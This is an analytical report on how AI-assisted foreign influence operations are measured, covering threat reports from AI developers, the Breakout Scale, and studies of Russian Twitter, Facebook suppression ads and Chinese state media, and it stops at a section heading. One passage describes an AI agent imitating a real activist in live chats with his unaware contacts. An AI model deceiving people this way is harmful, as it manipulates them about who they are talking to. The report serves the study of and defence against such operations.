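# AI persuasion across borders: effects, costs, attribution and defences

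## What cross-border influence is and how its effects are measured

Governments, state broadcasters, private firms and political movements all publish political content for people in other countries, and many now use AI to write it, translate it and manage the accounts that post it. Some publish under their own names, while others pose as local journalists or crowds of ordinary citizens. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a public believes or does, usually one that hides who is behind it. Definitions differ mostly in how much they emphasise concealment. The AI developer OpenAI, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), includes only deceptive attempts by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Anthropic, another AI developer, uses a wider definition in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which concealment is typical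 but not required. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

The audience for this material is people who regularly see news and political discussion from other countries online, including diasporas and speakers of widely shared languages such as English, Spanish and French. The China-origin network described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) joined the American debate over data centres and also targeted overseas Chinese.

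A person can come across foreign content without looking for it or leaving a domestic news site. For example, a reader in South Africa might open the website of the Sunday Independent, a national newspaper, and find a commentary by Dr Manuel Godsin, whose author note lists a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators found no trace of Godsin in Bergen's library or in Norway's national research register, and that the author photo matched a photo of a law student in St Petersburg. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, had been generating articles for African news sites, and many of the articles ran under Godsin's name.

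### Who sponsors the work, and who admits to it

Anthropic's nine published cases include four kinds of sponsor that work across borders: governments, state media, firms for hire and exile movements. Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that published human-rights reports under a borrowed Swiss identity. In another case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles that Sputnik Moldova and the news agency RIA Novosti then published. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 invented news sites in some 20 languages and took opposite political sides for different audiences. Anthropic could not confirm who LKM's customers were. Operators from the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an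 exiled opposition group, wrote for Iranians inside the country and abroad. Two more of the nine cases, in Kenya and Bangladesh, were domestic.

Covert content hides its foreign sponsor, while overt content, such as most state broadcasting, names it. The same sponsor often uses both, and material can pass from one to the other. "Malaysia Pulse", a fake news site run by a Turkish technology company, republished articles from Xinhua, Sputnik and other Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets without attribution, so that they read as independent Malaysian reporting. Passing a claim through other outlets or personas until its origin disappears is called source laundering. Invented journalists and think tanks are also used to hide a claim's origin, as in the Russian and Iranian cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

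### From production to changed behaviour

Whatever the sponsor, a campaign has to complete a chain. Its operators produce content, choose whom to target and distribute the content to them. Those people then have to see it, change their minds, and act differently as a result. A simple formula puts the later steps in order:

**people moved = audience × share exposed × persuasive effect × share of the effect that lasts**

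People are exposed to content when it appears in front of them, whether or not they read or believe it. The persuasive effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour among people exposed, compared with similar people who were not. Suppose a campaign targets a country of 10 million adults and 2 per cent of them, or 200,000 people, see its posts. If the posts shift opinion among them by 3 percentage points, the campaign has changed the opinions of 6,000 people. If a third of that shift lasts until polling day, the number falls to 2,000.

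Because the terms multiply, the total effect is zero if any term is zero. Articles that nobody opens have no effect, and neither does a widely watched video that leaves every viewer unmoved. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, collects studies in which AI models change people's views very effectively in conversation, but finds no evidence of the same effect in the real world. Both findings can hold because an experiment fixes exposure at or near 100 per cent, since everyone in the treated group gets the message, while a real campaign has to find its audience. In one Russian operation that OpenAI examined, a single prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most-seen tweet drew over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-seen drew 57 on an account with 827.

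The formula is a simplification. Many people who see a campaign's posts already agree with them, so they are not a random sample of the country and are harder to shift further. A change in attitude also doesn't automatically change a vote. Estimating votes requires a persuasive effect measured on votes, and any effect on turnout (whether people vote at all) has to be measured separately. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A survey measures the shift in attitude but not which of the two caused it.

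Some sponsors may not want the "persuade" step. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is a conversation with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about their study of fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread the stories, and the Clemson team tracked them through social media and into Google searches. On this account, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. The chain still applies, but the outcome to measure is searches or conversations, which an opinion poll could miss.

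### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers usually report effects on opinion in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If a policy is supported by 40 per cent of people who did not see a message and 42 per cent of people who did, the effect is 2 percentage points. The same difference is a relative increase of 5 per cent, which sounds much bigger.

The main difficulty in measuring a message's effect is finding similar groups of people who did and did not see it. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who sees the message. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and other characteristics, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. Outside researchers cannot randomise who sees a live covert campaign. They can test copies or imitations of its content, but participants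 may pay more attention than they would while scrolling. Observational studies use exposure that occurred without the researchers' involvement. This is more realistic, but people who follow a pro-Russian channel probably differed from everyone else before they followed it, and researchers have to separate that difference from the channel's effect.

An outside event can sometimes partly substitute for random assignment. In November 2025 X, formerly Twitter, began to show on each profile the country or region from which the account appeared to operate. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States, half of which X placed elsewhere. It measured how each half's posting changed between the seven weeks before the labels appeared and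 the fourteen weeks after. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both halves equally, such as a busy month for news. This works only if posting in the two halves would otherwise have moved in parallel, and the weekly figures from before the change showed no sign of divergence. Posting by the mismatched accounts fell by 13.1 per cent relative to the rest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.2 to 15.0.

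A confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. This interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. Chuai and colleagues estimated that the engagement each post received from its audience fell by 1.2 per cent, with an interval running from a 6.7 per cent fall to a 4.6 per cent rise. That interval includes zero, so they detected no effect, but they didn't show that there was none, since a 5 per cent fall would also fit the data.

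Wide intervals are a particular problem in this field because the effects are often small. When opinion is evenly split and an experiment has 1,000 people in each group, the interval extends about 4.4 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a true effect of 2 points may be indistinguishable from zero. With 20,000 people in each group, the interval extends about 1 point either side.

Chuai and colleagues also give a reason to be careful when interpreting an account's location. The mismatched accounts posted more scam and cryptocurrency material than the others but showed no distinctive party leaning. An inauthentic account, one that misrepresents who runs it, may belong to a fraudster with no political motive, and some owners of mismatched accounts may have moved abroad.

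### The Breakout Scale

Studies like these take months, but investigators who have just found an operation need to judge quickly how serious it is, with only a few accounts and links to go on. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, proposed a quick rating for this purpose in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, and revised it in a chapter of the investigators' guide by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). The rating depends on how many platforms carry the content and how many communities it reaches. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities.

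| Category | How far the content has spread | Example from Nimmo's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost one another and that nobody else reposts |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
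| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked it up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article with two embedded tweets from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian group behind the covert 2016 US election campaign |
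| Five | A politician or celebrity amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiling leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, action in the real world, in policy or in diplomacy | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation ran |

A newspaper lifts a claim to Category Four by bringing it to new readers, even if it doesn't endorse the claim. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because a candidate's remark prompts coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star reaches people who don't follow the news. Each episode of a long campaign gets its own rating. Spamouflage was mostly in Category Two but reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

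Nimmo states that the scale measures potential impact. It gives rough evidence about the exposure term in the formula, but none about the persuasive effect or how long it lasts. It also does not rank operations by audience size. OpenAI put the Godsin operation at the low end of Category Four because news sites ran its articles, although its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. It put Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category Three because no mainstream outlet took up its content.

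Raters also apply the categories loosely. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms. But Anthropic reported no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, so the operation looks like Category Two under Nimmo's rule.

Operations that do not need a large audience are even harder to measure. The MEK-linked operators had an AI agent study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* addresses this gap by proposing a framework that also counts individual conversations with AI and gradual efforts to join a community.

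### What AI companies' threat reports can establish

Much of the evidence on how operators use AI comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. These reports are useful because an AI company may see operators plan the campaign, pick targets and draft the text, whereas a social media company usually finds an operation after its posts are circulating. Anthropic, for example, recovered doctrine manuals, staff scoring systems and lists of banned words. Investigators can also search the open web for the generated text, and an exact match links a prompt to a published post.

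The company can see only what happens in its own product. In October 2025 a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI might not have learned of the launch if the user hadn't come back for help with editing. The user's papers also mentioned locally run Chinese models, whose prompts no American company can see.

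Operators' own figures cannot replace data on audiences. The Turkish firm's dashboards showed that its fake accounts had generated millions of views and likes for one Malaysian official. Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and the firm's software let a client order artificial views by the million. Even accurate view counts would not show whether the content changed opinions, because they include no comparison with people who did not see it.

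The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such operations are or whether they are growing. Choosing striking cases may also make operators look more inventive than most of them are. Catching operations early makes their reach look small. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, but in several cases it had closed the accounts before the operators could build an audience.

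## What covert campaigns did to attitudes, votes and turnout

The best evidence on whether covert campaigns change opinions or votes comes from the American presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. Operators in both years worked without today's language models, so the results are a baseline for comparison with campaigns that use them. Much of the research concerns the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram.

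### The 2016 Twitter panel

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential campaign. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and the end of October, and after the election asked them whether they had voted and for whom. The respondents also shared their Twitter account details, which let the researchers collect every post made in the eight months before election day by the accounts each person followed, about 1.2 billion posts. The researchers searched these for posts from accounts that Twitter had since identified as part of foreign state campaigns.

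About 63 per cent of users had at least one IRA post in their timelines, which scales up to roughly 32 million Americans. Few of these users followed a Russian account, and most of the posts reached them through retweets by ordinary accounts.

But the posts were very unevenly spread. One per cent of respondents, or 15 people, had 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent had 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, when the IRA was busiest, the average respondent's timeline held about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's timeline held no Russian posts. News posts also go disproportionately to heavy users, but the top 1 per cent had only 24 per cent of exposures to them.

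Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. Partisanship still predicted exposure after the researchers adjusted for demographics and for how much people used social media. They also looked for a second peak among strong Democrats, which might have appeared if the IRA had targeted both extremes equally on Twitter, but found none.

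Eady and colleagues looked for effects by comparing each respondent's later answers with their answers in April. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 on eight issues, including a border wall with Mexico and tariffs on China, and described their overall ideology. They also placed Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same scales, and the distance between the two placements showed how polarised a respondent thought the candidates were. The nine positions and nine distances gave 18 outcomes. For voting, the researchers compared the April ranking of Clinton and Trump with the October ranking and with the vote people reported. A broader measure also counted people who switched to a third party or stayed at home. The researchers ran every test twice, once using the number of Russian posts respondents were exposed to and once using whether they had been exposed to any.

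The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and attitudes, polarisation or votes. Two of the 36 estimates for attitudes and polarisation were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither showed greater polarisation. The central estimate for votes was that the posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

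### What a null result of this size rules out

A null result is more informative when the study has high statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. The interval on votes implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the panel had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of roughly 1.6 points. If the true shift had been 0.7 points, the figure Eady and colleagues quote for ordinary campaign advertising, the panel would have had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting it.

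For attitudes, Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests to check whether the data could rule out effects larger than a chosen size. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 30 points on one of the 100-point scales, 0.2 standard deviations would be 6 points. The panel is therefore good evidence against large shifts in attitudes, but much weaker evidence against effects as small as those political advertising usually has. One large field experiment they cite for comparison found that targeted issue ads moved opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the 0.2 threshold.

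The interval is more informative about whether Russian tweets decided the election. At its upper end, a net 0.78 per cent of Twitter users moved from Clinton to Trump. About 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter, so that is about 0.16 per cent of all adults. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the margin would move by about 0.33 points if Twitter users voted at the average rate and were spread evenly across the states. Trump won Michigan by less than 0.3 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77. Without even this largest effect, Clinton would have gained only Michigan, which was not enough for her to win. The central estimate is a slight shift towards Clinton.

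This may not be a full test of the campaign, because the heaviest viewers were mostly people who already preferred Trump, and someone who ranked him first in April couldn't be counted as switching towards him. The panel was therefore unlikely to detect persuasion among the people with most of the exposure. Their existing preference for Trump is also the simplest explanation for why the posts seem to have had so little effect.

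"Exposure" here also means potential exposure, so a post counts if an account the respondent followed published or retweeted it, even if the respondent never saw it. Counting unseen posts blurs the difference between heavily and lightly exposed people, which usually pulls an estimate towards zero. Comparing people with their own earlier answers controls for stable traits, but not for anything that changed during the campaign and affected both what they saw and how they voted. The comparison also misses any opinions the IRA had shifted before April 2016, because those are already in the baseline.

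Finally, the panel covers only Twitter. About 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook in 2016, and the IRA was active on Facebook too. Eady and colleagues looked only at the posts themselves, so they could not separately assess shared images and videos, or the hacking and leaking of documents that accompanied the social media campaign. Their null result therefore provides little evidence about the effects of these.

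### Other evidence on the same Russian accounts

An earlier panel study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), reached a similar conclusion with less data. It used two surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers had run the surveys for a different experiment and later obtained the identities of 4,256 IRA accounts from Twitter. They counted someone as having interacted with the IRA if the person had liked or retweeted one of its posts, followed one of its accounts, or had a friend who mentioned one.

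About 19 per cent of the respondents interacted with the IRA's accounts at some point. Bail and colleagues excluded anyone who had done so before the first survey from the main analysis, because they had no baseline measurement for them. That left 44 people who first interacted with the accounts between the surveys and 1,106 who had not done so by the second. The researchers found no significant change in any of the six outcomes they tested: two measures of hostility towards the other party, two of ideology, and two of which political accounts people followed.

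With 44 people in one group, a simple comparison of averages has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about plus or minus 0.3 standard deviations, which is too wide to detect a small effect. Bail and colleagues partly addressed this by using survey data from a longer period, February 2016 to April 2018, which raised the number of people with at least one interaction to 213. They also looked separately at people with two or more interactions and with three or more. Again they found no significant change, but the only outcome available over that period was a coarse one, a five-point ideology scale. The study had no data on voting. Its timing was also unfavourable because Twitter had by then suspended many of the accounts, and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to 100.

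The study's descriptive findings may be more useful than its null result. The best predictor of contact with the IRA was the extent to which a person already followed accounts from their own party. Even among people who had contact, interactions with IRA accounts made up only about 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

A few studies have found associations in the other direction. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper that found that Twitter users changed how often they posted and their tone after IRA bots contacted them. The working paper calls this finding correlational. Ruck and colleagues found that every 25,000 additional retweets of IRA posts predicted a rise of about 1 per cent in Trump's polling. But retweets and polls can both respond to the same campaign news, so a link between them over time is weak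 evidence that one caused the other.

### Who reached American voters in 2020

Outside researchers usually have to guess who saw a covert post, but Facebook's owner, Meta, logs what appears on each user's screen. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used those logs to study 49 networks that Meta had removed for deceiving people about who ran them. Thirteen had political or other strategic aims. The other 36 used American politics to draw people to websites where the operators could profit from their clicks. The study counted a view if a post was visible on screen for more than a quarter of a second. That is weak evidence that the user paid attention, but a much better measure of exposure than the number of people who could have seen the post.

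In the United States, the networks reached at least 37 million adult Facebook users (15 per cent of the platform's active users) and 3 million adult Instagram users (2 per cent) between June 2020 and February 2021. Meta had not caught every network or kept all the data, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Three networks accounted for over 70 per cent of the people reached. The largest was American and had 13.4 million viewers. Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, ran its fake profiles, which posed as ordinary citizens. The second, with about 10.5 million viewers, was a group in Kosovo that took over a comedy page and posted memes and links to sites that copied Fox News. The third had about 9.7 million viewers and also appears to have been after profit.

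At least 38 of the 49 networks, including 11 of the 13 political ones, were wholly or partly based abroad. The foreign share of the audience is harder to measure because many people saw more than one network. About 23 million of the Facebook users reached saw nothing from Rally Forge, and most of the networks that reached them were foreign businesses. But 88 per cent of the Facebook users who saw content from a political network had seen Rally Forge's.

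| Political networks, by origin | Approximate US viewers |
|---|---|
| Rally Forge (United States) | 13.4 million |
| Mexico and Venezuela, one network, almost all on Instagram | 2.8 million |
| Truthmedia, spread over a dozen countries | 2.0 million |
| Romania, one network | 394,000 |
| Roger Stone and associates (United States) | 224,000 |
| China, one network | 136,000 |
| Russia, five networks | 54,000 |
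| Iran, two networks | 2,600 |

The five Russian networks, including one that Meta attributed to military intelligence and two that it attributed to the IRA, together reached at most about 54,000 people, assuming nobody saw more than one of them. That is strikingly few given how much of the public discussion concerned Russia. On these figures, a single American marketing firm reached about 250 times as many people. Meta may, however, have removed the Russian networks before they could grow, or missed others.

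Even the people the networks reached saw little of their content. In the 41 days before the election, it made up on average 0.3 per cent of the political posts these users saw on Facebook, and 3 per cent or more for the most exposed 1 per cent. These users were older and more conservative than Facebook users in general, and they already saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Most saw the posts through other people. Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million users, while reshares by users unconnected to it reached 13 million.

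Appel and colleagues also tried to measure effects, using nearly 73,000 users who had agreed to take surveys and share their data. Only two networks, the Kosovo group and another in North Macedonia, had reached enough of these users to analyse. In the raw data, users who had seen the networks' content were worse at telling true claims from false ones and clicked on more partisan news than those who had not. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for what the users had been like beforehand. They concluded that their estimates were too vulnerable to unmeasured differences between viewers and non-viewers to show whether the networks had an effect. The same caution applies to the study of turnout below, which used the same method of adjustment.

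### Ads that discouraged voting

A campaign can also help a candidate by getting the other side's supporters to stay at home, which might work even if nobody's opinion of the candidates changes. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examines Facebook ads from 2016 for this effect and reports a drop in turnout of 1.9 points among people who saw them. This is the most prominent evidence that covert political advertising changed behaviour.

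The researchers recruited a sample resembling the American voting-age population and asked them to install an app called EScope for the last six weeks of the campaign. It worked like an ad-blocker, except that it recorded ads and left them in place. The survey firm GfK and the voter-data firm TargetSmart then matched participants to state voting records. This gave the study two advantages over the Twitter panels. The researchers could see which ads appeared in front of each person, and they had an official record of voting for many participants. When someone's details did not match the voter files exactly, the researchers could not tell whether that person had not voted or the match had failed, so they used a statistical model to estimate whether the person had voted.

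The researchers identified 59,771 suppression ads using a dictionary of terms drawn partly from known Russian material. Some of the ads called for an election boycott or gave false information about how to vote. Others promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate of the viewer's own party. This definition is broad, since it counts an ad urging a Democrat to vote for a third party as suppression even though the ad encourages voting.

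Non-white users in the targeted areas received the ads nearly ten times as often as white users in white-majority counties outside the battleground states, according to Young Mie Kim, who led the study (Barncard, *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*). Income and education did not explain the difference.

People who saw the ads differed from people who did not, so Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing to compare them. This method gives more weight to unexposed participants who resemble the exposed group, so that the two groups are similar on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party, candidate preference and past voting. After weighting, turnout was 67.75 per cent among the unexposed and 65.89 per cent among the exposed, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of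 about 0.5 to 3.2 points.

### Whether the ads caused the drop

Kim and colleagues checked the result in three ways. They found no sign of a spurious effect in a placebo test using 2012 turnout, which ads in 2016 could not have affected. Their sensitivity analysis suggested that an unmeasured difference would have to be implausibly strong to explain the gap. When they compared only pairs of people identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap was larger, at 5.7 points, though few participants had an exact match.

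The result also depends on the comparison group. The main estimate compares people who saw suppression ads with everyone who did not. Turnout was still lower when they were compared only with people who had seen other political ads, but the difference was no longer significant. There was also no significant difference when they were compared with people who had seen no political ads. These comparisons use fewer people, so some loss of significance is expected. But ordinary political ads were associated with higher turnout in the same data, so part of the 1.86-point difference may come from other campaigns mobilising people in the comparison group. The clearest sign that suppression ads kept people at home would be lower turnout than among people who saw no political ads, and the study did not detect that.

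The advertiser chose who saw the ads, and that choice could distort the result. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection can't, because people do not choose which ads they see. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio, for its report *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026), that the sponsors went after "weaker links", meaning Democrats who disliked their party's candidate or distrusted politics in general. Such people are less likely to vote even if they see no ad. Balancing on party, candidate preference and past turnout removes some of this problem, but it can't account for behaviour that Facebook's targeting system picked up and a survey did not ask about. Kim was also a lead author on the 2020 networks study, in which the team applied entropy balancing to people who had seen deceptive content and declined to draw any causal conclusion.

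Randomised studies of digital advertising give another reason for caution. Aggarwal et al. (2023) ran a field experiment with 2 million people and concluded that even large digital campaigns in presidential elections are likely to have modest effects on who turns out. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) describe earlier studies in which geographically targeted Facebook ads had slightly negative and statistically insignificant effects on turnout. These results don't rule out an average drop of 1.86 points, particularly as discouraging a reluctant voter may be easier than motivating one, but that would be a large effect for Facebook ads.

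The figure of 14.2 per cent that featured in much of the coverage is the gap in turnout between non-white people in mostly non-white counties of battleground states who saw the ads and white people in mostly white counties elsewhere who did not. The two groups differ in race and place as well as in exposure, and Kim and colleagues put the overall turnout gap between white and non-white Americans that year at about 12 points. They also report a fairer comparison, between exposed and unexposed people within the targeted group, and that gap is even larger, at 17.3 points. But they note that the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise. An effect of that size would mean that the ads kept home about one in six of the people who saw them, which is hard to reconcile with anything in the experimental literature.

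The study does not support the claim that the ads led to 4.7 million fewer votes. That number is about 1.86 per cent of the voting-age population, so it would be right only if every adult in the country had seen the ads. If a quarter of adults had seen them, the same effect would come to about 1.2 million votes. The paper makes a similar mistake in putting Clinton's two-point lead in the popular vote at 4.9 million votes; it was about 2.9 million.

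Nobody has published a figure for how many of the sponsors were foreign. All of the ads came from groups that had not reported to the Federal Election Commission or the tax authorities, which included domestic groups as well as the IRA. In their media brief, Kim and colleagues refer to "undisclosed groups—including foreign election interference campaigns" without separating the foreign groups from the domestic ones. Barncard's account for the university says that the IRA bought "many" of the ads, while Wisconsin Public Radio says "some". The paper reproduces one ad in which the IRA, posing as a Black American group, told readers not to vote. The IRA also used interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." to target its ads. Russian operators certainly tried to suppress votes, but the 1.86-point estimate covers all the sponsors together, and the study has no separate estimate for the Russian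 ones.

Kim and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the null findings from Twitter, and differences between the studies give this some support. Their study covered paid Facebook ads that told particular people to stay at home, whereas the Twitter studies covered unpaid tweets of every kind. Eady and colleagues did count staying at home in their broadest measure of voting, but they relied on what people said they had done, and their heavily exposed respondents were mostly strong Republicans. A campaign to keep Black Democrats from voting could have worked without being detected in their data.

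### Harms that these designs would miss

Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist who studies influence operations, thinks their impact is overstated. The evidence on direct effects mostly supports him, since the Twitter panels leave little room for a large effect and the turnout study can't separate the ads' effect from differences in who received them. Looking at political science more generally, Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) argue in *Big if true* that many studies over the past two decades have promoted a fragile picture of voters as easily swayed by minor stimuli.

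The main objection is that a campaign may do harm without persuading the people who see it. Eady and colleagues themselves suggest that Russia's social media campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Many people came to doubt that the 2016 result was legitimate, and they think this distrust may have made some Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

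The studies above all compare people who saw more covert content with people who saw less, so they cannot detect an effect that is equal in both groups, however large it is. For example, someone who never saw a Russian tweet could still hear about Russian interference on the evening news and lose confidence in elections as a result. Bail and colleagues mention other indirect effects. A covert account might change which issues people talk about, affect how journalists and candidates behave, or draw a real person into an argument that makes their friends think worse of the other party.

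The objection is a good one, but no measurement backs it up. Eady and colleagues infer the loss of trust from the public debate after 2016, and do not estimate how much of it Russia caused. American politicians were also telling voters that elections were rigged, and a survey showing that trust has fallen can't separate their effect from the IRA's. The survey work in the 2020 networks study did ask about the legitimacy of the election, but it compared people who had seen two commercial networks with people who had not, so it would also miss any loss of trust that reached both groups through public debate.

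Shapiro's view and the argument about distrust are also more compatible than they seem. If people lose faith in elections because they believe foreign interference succeeded, exaggerating its success adds to the distrust, and a widely reported figure such as 4.7 million lost votes could do some of that harm whatever effect the ads had. Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling a random half of a survey's participants about a real operation, giving only some of that half accurate information about how few people it reached, and then asking everyone how much they trust the election result.

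## What foreign state media and influencers do to opinion

Researchers can test state broadcasts and influencers' videos in randomised experiments, and the results look very different from those of the Twitter panels. In one experiment, two videos moved opinion by 38 percentage points. Most of this material is overt, but some comes from outlets and influencers whose ties to a foreign government are disputed or unknown.

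### Chinese and American state videos in 19 countries

Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2022), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, showed real government videos to people in 19 countries, including Argentina, Egypt, India, Kenya, Singapore and Britain. The team analysed more than 20,000 items from Chinese and American state outlets to find typical messages, according to an article by one of the researchers (*China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally*, The Diplomat, 2024). The Chinese videos were clearly labelled with their source and were accurate but slanted. Some showed China's legislature responding to public demands, and others showed new infrastructure and falling poverty. The American videos praised civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship.

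The researchers randomly assigned 6,276 people to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature videos. Participants then said whether they preferred the Chinese or the American political and economic models, using a six-point scale, as Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America’s* reports.

| Videos watched | Preferred the Chinese political model | Preferred the Chinese economic model |
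|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| Two Chinese videos | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese, one American | 32% | 40% |

With groups this large, chance cannot explain a rise from 16 to 54 per cent. But the percentage counts everyone on the Chinese side of the scale, however weak their preference. If 38 people in every 100 moved a single step, from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, the share preferring the Chinese model would rise by 38 points, while the average answer would move by less than half a step. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), the journal version, reports more modestly in its abstract that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one.

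In *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023), the American videos raised preference for the American political model by only 8 points, but they had far fewer people left to convert than the Chinese videos did. A fairer measure is the persuasion rate, the share of people won over among those who didn't already agree with the message. If everyone in the baseline group who didn't prefer the Chinese model leaned towards the American one, the Chinese videos converted 38 of a possible 84 people in every 100, or 45 per cent, and the American videos converted 8 of a possible 16, or 50 per cent. The mixed group has the same problem, since two equally persuasive videos would still produce a net shift towards the less popular side. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Chinese state videos can persuade, but weak evidence that they persuade better than American ones.

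The Chinese videos worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and less well in the Middle East, Europe and North America. Comparisons between individual countries would be much less reliable, because an average of 330 participants per country leaves only about 80 in each group.

### Forced viewing and immediate questions

Participants had to watch the videos, and the researchers measured their opinions straight afterwards, before the effect could fade. After two videos praising China, participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. In ordinary life, viewers would also come across other accounts of China. The shift in the mixed group was 16 points instead of 38, although those participants saw an American video in place of one of the Chinese ones.

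Forced viewing also changes who is in the audience. *News from Afar* (Green-Riley, Kertzer and colleagues, 2020) points out that worries about outlets such as RT and Al Jazeera assume that these outlets reach significant audiences abroad. Researchers can study this problem with a design introduced in *Persuading the Enemy*, which lets some participants choose what to watch and assigns videos to others. Naoki Egami and colleagues applied an extended version to CGTN, China's international broadcaster. According to the summary in *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), few people chose to watch CGTN, those who did already liked China, and the people it persuaded most were the least likely to choose it.

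Multiplying the 38-point effect by the size of CGTN's real audience would therefore overstate how many people the channel converts. If 100,000 people in a country watch it, the experimental effect implies 38,000 converts. But if three-quarters of those viewers already prefer the Chinese model, only 25,000 can be converted, and a persuasion rate of 45 per cent gives about 11,000. Some of those would presumably return to their earlier view, and the experiment can't show how many.

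### A pro-Beijing news group in Taiwan's 2020 election

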